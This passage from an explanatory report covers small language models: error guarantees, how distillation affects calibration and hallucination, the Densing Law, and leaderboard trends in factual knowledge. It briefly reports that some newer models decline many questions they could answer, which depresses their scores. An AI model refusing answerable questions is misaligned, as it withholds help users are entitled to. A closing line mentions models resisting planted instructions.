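This makes the test strict. With 20 thresholds, about the average in the study, a model that keeps all 200 answers meets a 20% target only if at most 24 of them (12%) are wrong, and a 10% target only if at most eight (4%) are wrong.

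Of the 22 combinations of model and test in Shen's study, only three met the 20% target, and none met the 10% target:

| Model and test | Questions kept | Errors among them on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The strongest model failed the 10% target because there were too few practice questions. Its error rate on ARC was probably below 10%, but confirming that would take roughly 2,000 questions. The weakest models failed because their confidence is almost useless for finding errors. Qwen2.5 0.5B gets two thirds of the ARC questions wrong, and more practice questions would not help because no confidence threshold removes enough of those errors.

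The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those used to choose the thresholds. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the answers of whoever receives the other questions. If the small model keeps a share *q* of the questions, the error rate of the whole system is

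q × (small model's error rate) + (1 − q) × (stronger model's error rate on the rest)

On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B would pass more than half of the questions (56%) to a stronger model. If the stronger model got 10% of those wrong, the overall error rate would be about 12%.

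## Does a small model inherit reliability from the large model that taught it?

A small model inherits only part of its teacher's reliability. It can pick up good calibration if it learns from the teacher's probabilities and those are well calibrated. It picks up little of the teacher's factual knowledge, and training on the teacher's answers can teach it to state facts it does not know. Small reasoning models trained on a large model's text are mostly less accurate on factual questions than the models they started from. There is little evidence on how distillation affects performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the experiments below did not measure prompt sensitivity.

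### Three ways to teach a student

The simplest kind of distillation trains the student on the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, developers often discard the bad answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining answers token by token. This works even with a closed model, because it needs only text. But the text contains only one token at each position and doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. Sampling many answers to each prompt preserves some of that information, which is lost if developers keep only the most likely answer.

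The second kind trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Both models process the same text, and at each position the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position as

loss = −τ² × Σ softmax(z_T/τ) × log softmax(z_S/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. z_T and z_S are the teacher's and student's raw scores for a token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

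The temperature, τ, controls how flat these probabilities are. At τ = 1 they stay as they are, while at τ = 2 a 90/10 split becomes 75/25, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. The factor τ² keeps training steps similar in size across temperatures. The same temperature is applied to both models, so a student that matches its teacher perfectly at one temperature matches it at all of them. Real matches are imperfect, and temperature determines which mismatches matter most. Busbridge and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and found that 1 worked best at every model size.

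In the third kind, on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher computes its own probability for each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. The student therefore gets corrections to its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's text.

OpenBMB used this method for MiniCPM5-1B. It trained separate teachers for mathematics, code, factual questions and writing, then distilled them into one model. The model's page reports gains in mathematics, code and instruction following but gives no calibration results, so it doesn't show whether distillation caused the model's frequent refusals.

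### A teacher that is 60% sure

Suppose a teacher gives 60% probability to "1912" and 40% to "1913" as the year a bridge opened. The teacher is calibrated, so on questions like this its first choice is right 60% of the time. Let *q* be the probability the student gives to "1912".

If the training text contains only the teacher's top answer, the loss is −log *q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 100%. The student becomes certain, but on such questions it is still right only 60% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.40. If the student learns from the probabilities instead, the loss is

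−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 60%, at 0.67. At *q* = 99% it is 1.85, so training pushes the student back towards the teacher's uncertainty.

On-policy distillation usually minimises a different quantity, the reverse KL divergence:

*q* log(*q*/0.6) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/0.4)

This loss is also lowest at 60%. But if the student becomes certain of "1912", it rises to only 0.51, whereas the previous loss grows without limit. On-policy distillation therefore penalizes a student less for dropping one of the teacher's answers.

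Busbridge and colleagues compared the first two cases in students with 198 million parameters. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated when predicting the next token of real text. Those that learned only from the teacher's most likely token were overconfident. Increasing the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens improved calibration in the first group and worsened it in the second.

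The overconfident students learned what their training rewarded. Their confidence matched how often they agreed with the teacher's top choice, but that choice was sometimes wrong. The experiment tested only very small models on next-token prediction, so it doesn't show how well larger students judge whole answers.

### Copying the wrong confidence

The teachers in that experiment had only been through pretraining, which tends to produce good calibration. Post-trained teachers are often overconfident, and matching their probabilities can pass this on. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured the effect on AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice test of algebra problems. It also trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the teacher's hidden states, and used the probe's probabilities to teach a second student:

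| Model | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 points |
| Student taught with the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
| Student taught with the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

The student therefore learned its overconfidence largely from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's hidden states contained better information about its uncertainty than its output did. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a similar signal to train Qwen3 14B to state better-calibrated confidence percentages, though the model learned from itself rather than from a separate teacher. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

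A student model can become overconfident even when its teacher is calibrated, because it can copy the teacher's confidence while being right less often. Matching the teacher can therefore improve the student's accuracy without improving its calibration. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) also makes this general point.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a worked solution. The help gives the teacher good reason to be confident, but the student has to answer without it. After this training, Qwen3 8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97% on science questions and from 97% to nearly 100% on tasks that involve software tools.

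Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse, but their figures don't support that for calibration. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. The training more clearly harmed discrimination on the tool tasks. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, largely because many answers had the same confidence and ties count as failures.

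The remedy replaces the teacher's percentage with the student's own success rate over several attempts. On the tool tasks, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.23 and raised the discrimination score to 0.56, with no loss of accuracy. It could be used with a larger teacher, because it depends only on how often the student succeeds.

Standard on-policy distillation also does little to correct tokens the student is already sure about. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to

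(log p_T − log p_S) × (1 − p_S)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. If the student gives a token 60% and the teacher gives it 30%, the result is −0.28. If the student gives it 99% and the teacher 50%, the disagreement is larger but the result is only −0.007, a correction about 40 times smaller.

In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, the student gave more than 90% probability to 72% of the tokens it wrote, but these tokens accounted for only 2.4% of the total correction. They replaced the standard formula with p_T − p_S, which keeps the correction large when a confident student disagrees with its teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the average score on five maths tests rose from 44.4% to 51.8%. On MATH-500, one of the five tests, the student was also better calibrated than one trained with the standard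 formula. With three other teacher–student pairs, the average score rose by only one or two points.

### Facts the teacher knows and the student doesn't

In early 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

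However, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations didn't improve the students' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and adding more conversations sometimes lowered it. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and raters without expertise could easily miss the errors. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT conversations.

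Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Training on about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions greatly improved accuracy on that benchmark, though some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

Distillation can also make a small model fabricate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

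Later work suggests how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which learning new facts made models more likely to give the newly learned answers, even in unrelated contexts. In another study, models responded to unfamiliar questions the way their fine-tuning examples had responded to unfamiliar ones.

A teacher's text is likely to contain many facts the student doesn't know. Suppose a teacher knows the birth years of 1,000 obscure chemists, the student knows 50 of them, and the training text gives a definite year for every chemist. The student may not have the capacity to store the other 950 years, but it can still learn to answer questions about unfamiliar chemists with a definite year. Adding the teacher's "I don't know" replies doesn't solve this, because they mark gaps in the teacher's knowledge, not the student's.

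Gekhman and colleagues did not use a teacher model, so applying their findings to distillation is an inference. On-policy distillation should reduce the problem, because the teacher gives a low probability to a wrong year that the student generates. But a teacher that can produce the right year will give that year a higher probability than "I don't know", so the student still doesn't learn to abstain.

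A teacher can be trained to give more suitable feedback. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to train a student to check which claims are reliable before committing to an answer. A stronger teacher grades the student's own reliability estimates, so it can correct those estimates as well as factual errors.

### Does matching probabilities reduce fabrication?

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether learning from a teacher's probabilities reduces hallucination in students with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions with fine-tuning that also rewarded the student for matching a teacher of 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. The students then summarised news articles. These are the factual consistency scores on one set of articles, XSUM, with the strongest weight on the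 teacher's probabilities:

| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 77.6% |

The gains are small, and most of the study's differences are no larger than the variation between training settings. A second measure of hallucination sometimes worsened. On XSUM, for example, the share of text it classed as factual fell from 91.2% to 89.7% for Llama 2. The Llama 2 student also trained on text its teacher had written, so its result doesn't show the effect of the probabilities alone.

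These summaries test errors against a supplied document, so they don't show whether matching probabilities would reduce false answers from memory.

### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its large model R1 to train a series of smaller models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared four of them with the models DeepSeek had started from:

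| Starting model | SimpleQA: before → after | TriviaQA: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

R1, the teacher, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA. Training on its reasoning text brought none of the students much closer to those scores, and the smallest student lost the most accuracy. The training therefore did not pass on R1's factual knowledge.

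Yao and colleagues describe the lower scores as more hallucination, but accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Distilled models also sometimes failed by repeating the same reasoning until they reached the length limit, rather than by making a false statement. In a distilled 7B model, repeated flawed reasoning appeared in 10% of failed responses on SimpleQA and 18% on TriviaQA.

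The evidence on calibration is weak. Yao and colleagues measured calibration using the agreement among ten answers to each TriviaQA question. The distilled Qwen2.5 14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, compared with about 0.112 before distillation. Qwen3 14B, which also learned from a larger model, had an ECE of 0.183, compared with 0.110 for its base model. Other kinds of post-training can also harm calibration, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation.

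They also report that distillation removed information about uncertainty from the hidden states, but the published numbers look like a mistake. Their table is meant to show how accurately a probe predicts whether an answer will be right. For the distilled Llama 8B, the probe's accuracy falls from 63.2% to 47.2%, and both figures are identical to the model's TriviaQA scores. The same is true of three other models in the table, both before and after training.

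Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, made a fairer comparison, between distilled models and ordinary assistants of the same size. The distilled models, which had 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, hallucinated more on three tests. Their teacher, R1, also hallucinated more on these tests than DeepSeek-V3, which has no comparable reasoning training. The distilled models may therefore have inherited this weakness from R1.

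Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found R1 more accurate than V3 on factual questions. Li and Ng used different tests, including one in which a model judges supplied answers instead of recalling one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of full reasoning training on hallucination as still under debate.

### A student can copy doubt as well as confidence

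*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive a model's reasoning sounds with how confident the model is internally. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from R1 sounded more decisive than R1 but was less accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the distilled model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning averaged 0.68 on a decisiveness scale from 0 to 1.

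They also compared the student with the ordinary Qwen3 8B, which sounded less decisive despite having higher token probabilities. Yao and colleagues list the smaller Qwen3 models as distilled too, so this is closer to a comparison of two students with different teachers than a clean test of distillation.

A better-controlled comparison tested the same models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning written by R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5 7B. Confidence estimated from the hidden states rose slightly in both. The students had learned to write hesitations and self-corrections without becoming less confident internally. Their doubtful wording was therefore no better a warning to users than the confident wording earlier students had copied from ChatGPT.

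### When the teacher is much larger

Busbridge and colleagues trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that, beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse at predicting text. This effect is called the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, its probabilities became harder for the student to reproduce.

Size alone doesn't determine where this happens. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's result depended on how well the teacher predicted text, regardless of whether that came from more parameters or more training. They attribute the gap to differences in what the two models can represent and how well they can learn it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) also shows that developers can make a teacher easier or harder to distil without changing its size.

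When students learned from full probabilities, larger teachers made the 198-million-parameter students underconfident, relative to the teacher, on tokens the students were unsure about. The capacity gap did not make the students more overconfident in this setting. The gap can therefore make a student too confident or not confident enough, depending on what the student copies.

Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data or computing power, a model trained the ordinary way predicts text at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient when those resources are limited and a suitable teacher already exists.

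### Unfamiliar tasks and new wording

The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained improved mainly on tasks that their training text covered well. They matched the teacher's style in ordinary conversations but not its accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence about performance under distribution shift, but it doesn't show that a distilled student loses more accuracy under that shift than an equally accurate model trained another way.

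Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on tool tasks and tested it on chemistry questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.60 with standard self-distillation and 0.36 when the target was the student's own success rate, so some of the improvement in calibration carried over to a new subject. A larger teacher might give different results.

None of these experiments compared how consistently a distilled student and a similar model trained without a teacher answer across paraphrases or prompt templates. Distillation could make a student more consistent if the teacher gives the same answer to many wordings of each question. It could also make the student depend on the wording of its training prompts if each question appears in only one form. To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same prompts, one with a teacher's probabilities and one with ordinary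 answers, and test both on new wordings and new subjects.

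## Have the gaps narrowed as small models improved?

Small models now reason much better than older models of the same size, and some are less likely to guess when they lack the facts to answer. But their factual knowledge has improved little, and the best models are now further ahead of them. Results on prompt sensitivity are mixed, and there is too little evidence on calibration and unfamiliar tasks to show a trend.

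### Three meanings of catching up

The claim that small models are catching up can mean that models of a given size improve over time, that they get closer to the best model of the day, or that they reach the level an older, larger model once had. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, here are some accuracy scores on AA-Omniscience, all from the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026:

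| | Leading models when the test came out (November 2025) | Leading models in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters | 17.3% (Qwen3 32B) | 21.0% (Qwen3.5 27B) |
| Most accurate model | 41.4% (Grok 4) | 55.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gap | 24 points | 35 points |

The newer Qwen model scored higher on factual knowledge than the older one, despite being slightly smaller. It also beat the 19.4% scored by Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. But the best score had risen even more, so the gap between Qwen and the best model was 11 points wider than before.

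Qwen3.5 27B overtook Llama 3.1 70B only when it reasoned before answering, which Llama was not trained to do. With reasoning switched off, Qwen scored 15.7% and was still behind Llama.

### The Densing Law

The best-known claim of rapid catching up is the Densing Law, which states that the capability per parameter of language models doubles about every 3.5 months. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describe how Xiao and colleagues arrived at it in 2024. They defined

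capability density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend to 29 open base models and found that the maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months. Later accounts give the figure as 3.5 months. At the 3.5-month rate, density grows about 11-fold in a year, so a new small model should match a model ten times its size released about a year earlier.

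The law describes the best models at each date, not typical ones. It is also based on standard benchmarks, where better reasoning can raise a score without new knowledge. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall.

### A test of rare facts

Li built *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and later revised, to test whether factual knowledge follows the same trend. A model cannot work out by reasoning that the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810. It has to have stored the year, so more efficient reasoning should not help much. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points.

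The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 come from Wikidata, 345 ask about computer scientists, and Li added the other 97 mostly by hand. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, or into the seventh tier if all six got it wrong.

The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the second includes one about who composed the *Enigma Variations*. The question about Eliot is in the fifth tier, and the seventh includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

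A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Abstentions and wrong answers both count as zero. For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit was

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀ *P*

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion and 56% for 100 billion. It explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Extra size helps most on the fourth tier, where ten times as many parameters add about 30 points. They add only 7 points on the first tier, which nearly every model finds easy, and 2 on the seventh.

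In mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explains 67% of the variation, while active parameter count explains only 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments.

To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ *P* + β₂ × (release date in months)

β₂ is the monthly gain for a model of fixed size. In this sample, a tenfold increase in parameters is worth 14.9 points, so a doubling is worth about 4.5. If density doubled every 3.5 months, newer models should gain about 1.29 points a month (+0.0129 as a fraction). The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (+0.0013), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

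The result excludes the Densing Law's rate for these questions but is consistent with slower progress. At the top of the confidence interval, density would double about every 14 months, and a small model would need nearly four years to match one ten times larger. At the central estimate, it would need nearly ten years.

Li ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for other tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU:

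| Test | Open models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |

This comparison matters because Li's method follows the average model, while the Densing Law follows the best ones. Li's method can detect improvement, since it shows clear progress on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on reasoning. It shows almost none on SimpleQA, the only other purely factual test in the table, although ten models are too few for much confidence.

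### Could the flat trend be a mistake?

Li, the paper's only author, made the first version in about four days, with AI agents generating the paper, code and questions. Nobody reviewed it before release. When Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code, they found that it didn't follow the paper's scoring rule. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, which mostly helped small models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

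These faults badly distorted the results when the test was used to estimate the sizes of closed models from what they know. Correcting both reduced the estimates for the leading models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li accepted that the method could not yet estimate closed models' sizes reliably.

The flat time trend was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with controls for developer and model family, without reasoning variants, without the open models used to sort the questions, and under both scoring rules. The slope stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every refit. When Li's revision removed 89 ambiguous questions and stopped penalising wrong answers, the slope moved only from −0.10 to +0.13.

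The selection of questions is a bigger problem for the link with size. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller sorting model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, which builds some of the link into the test. Leaving the sorting models out of the regression doesn't fix this, because the test still uses the questions they selected.

Li's main fit also excluded models that refused too often or that post-training had damaged. In the 100 models used for the time trend, size alone explains 82% of the variation, rather than 91%. Neither choice would obviously hide progress over time, though, and Li didn't select the SimpleQA questions.

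Refusals could hide progress, because a fact that a model has stored but declines to state counts as missing. Some newer models decline far more often than older ones. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%.

If newer open models have also become more cautious, the trend understates what they know. Results from the first version of the test are somewhat reassuring, because its penalty for wrong answers favoured cautious models and scores still showed no upward trend. But no scoring rule can measure knowledge that a model leaves out of its answers.

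Changes in training data are the hardest objection to answer. Li attributes the flat trend to the nature of facts, which can't be compressed the way a skill can, but the trend would look the same if developers had spent the extra training on other things. A small model sells better if it writes good code than if it knows when a town was founded, and a reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's article doubted that training on very obscure facts makes economic sense.

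Training affects how much a model of a given size can recall. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B did as well on Li's questions as typical models about four times larger. The newer Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total but did only as well as a typical model with 18 billion.

### The leaders have pulled away

AA-Omniscience shows more directly how far small models are from the best ones. In the original November 2025 paper by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. GPT-5.5 led their April 2026 leaderboard with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 led the September one with 67%.

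Small models scored far lower. In the same month, Artificial Analysis reported 16% for Qwen3.5 9B, 9% for Ling 3.0 Tiny (roughly 8 billion parameters) and 8% for MiniCPM5-2B. The last figure may understate how many questions the model could answer correctly, since it declines to answer most of them.

Qwen3.5 9B was 51 points behind the leader. In November 2025, a model that got every question wrong would have been only 39 points behind, so the gap has grown no matter which small model is used as the starting point. The leaders' developers don't publish parameter counts, so it is unclear whether the rise in the leading score came from larger models, better training or both.

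Small changes in these scores mean little. Qwen3.5 9B scored 14.7% in March and 16% in September, although the parameters of a released open model don't change. GPT-5 and Grok 4 likewise scored 39% in the paper and 41% on the March leaderboard.

The series can't continue past September because Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October, and most models score lower on it without having got worse. The drop from 21% for Qwen3.5 27B on the original test to about 17% for Qwen3.8 27B on the new one therefore doesn't show that Qwen's models of this size declined.

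Version 1.1 does ease one concern, that the leading models might have seen the test's public questions in training. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### Successive models of the same size

The March leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues allows a few comparisons between generations at nearly the same size. All the Qwen models here reasoned before answering, and the last column follows from the other two:

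| Older → newer model | Right | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B → Qwen3.5 0.8B | 5.5% → 1.1% | 92% → 37% | 87% → 36% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) → Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 84% → 80% | 73% → 70% |
| Qwen3 32B → Qwen3.5 27B | 17.3% → 21.0% | 82% → 80% | 68% → 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% → 17.9% | 75% → 85% | 60% → 70% |

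Knowledge has not generally improved. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen models score about the same, and only the gain of almost four points at around 30 billion parameters is larger than the usual variation between leaderboards. The smallest Qwen model guesses far less than its predecessor but gets almost nothing right. Llama 3.3 70B guesses more than Llama 3.1 70B and gives more wrong answers.

Llama 4 Scout did worse still, with 14.6% right. Li suspected that frequent refusals explained its low score on the rare-fact questions. Refusals can't explain much of this score, because Scout gave a wrong answer to 78% of the questions it didn't get right.

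The same leaderboard has no Gemma generation before Gemma 3, but Li tested three generations. Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8%, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0%. Gemma 4's larger size accounts for about a point, so there was no real gain after Gemma 3.

The earlier gain is doubtful too. Li also lists the plain share of questions each model answered correctly, which was 48.6%, 48.1% and 48.6%. The tiers are nearly equal in size, so the two measures should almost agree, as they do for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They differ for Gemma 2, which may mean that some of its results are missing or wrong.

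### Less guessing in some cheap models

Closed families show bigger changes. Their sizes are secret, so these are comparisons at the same price tier and not at the same size. The figures again come from the March leaderboard:

| Model | Right | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.2% | 78% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.0% | 42% | 36% |
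| Claude 4.5 Haiku, without reasoning | 13.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 18.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.4% | 82% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.5% | 82% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 18.2% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 22.2% | 42% | 33% |

Anthropic cut the wrong answers of its cheapest tier by about two thirds over two generations. None of that came from added knowledge, since Claude 4.5 Haiku gets fewer questions right than Claude 3 Haiku did. By contrast, the accuracy of Google's Flash-Lite doubled in one generation, but the model remained about as likely to guess. Accuracy follows size so closely in open models that Google may have made Flash-Lite bigger, in which case the gain would not show what a small model can learn.

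The improvement in OpenAI's small models depends on reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 mini had about as much knowledge as GPT-4.1 mini and guessed slightly more. With medium reasoning, it gave less than half as many wrong answers. A company that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose most of the improvement from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini.

The change looks even larger on Li's three hardest tiers. When GPT-4.1 mini didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 98% or 99% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for GPT-5 mini and nano. Many questions in these tiers explicitly invite the model to say it doesn't know, which probably makes abstaining easier.

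Hallucination against a supplied document has also fallen without extra parameters, as the two versions of Qwen3 4B showed in Roig's tests.

### Prompt sensitivity, calibration and unfamiliar tasks

Newer small models are not reliably less sensitive to prompts than older ones, according to ARC scores from Qin and colleagues, which allow comparisons between generations of Qwen and Llama but not of Gemma. Lower scores mean less sensitivity. Among Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 1.37 in Qwen2 to 1.57 in Qwen2.5, then fell only to 1.50 in Qwen3. The 72-billion-parameter model improved slightly between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, so the gap between the 7B and 72B models grew from 0.07 to 0.30. Llama's small models improved, from 1.69 for Llama-2 7B Chat to 1.47 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B.

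Qin and colleagues also tried paraphrased and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks. Larger models were again steadier, but that experiment doesn't compare generations.

With one exception, the main studies of calibration in small models can't show a trend over time. Shen tested several model families, as did Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but neither study included two generations of the same family at the same size. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* did, and found that calibration got worse between the original Gemma models and Gemma 3.

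Calibration error should still fall on tests where small models have become more accurate, because their stated confidence tends to be high either way.

Most tests of distribution shift also cover only one generation of models, so they can't show whether the gaps have narrowed. Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3 but no earlier Gemma, and Cao, Zhang and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on story problems but no earlier Qwen. Pleiss compared generations in a chess study but did not match the models for size.

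Cheap models have clearly overtaken older, more expensive ones in resisting planted instructions. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.4 on the harder of OpenAI's two tests. Developers can train for this resistance directly, and it doesn't require a model to store more facts.
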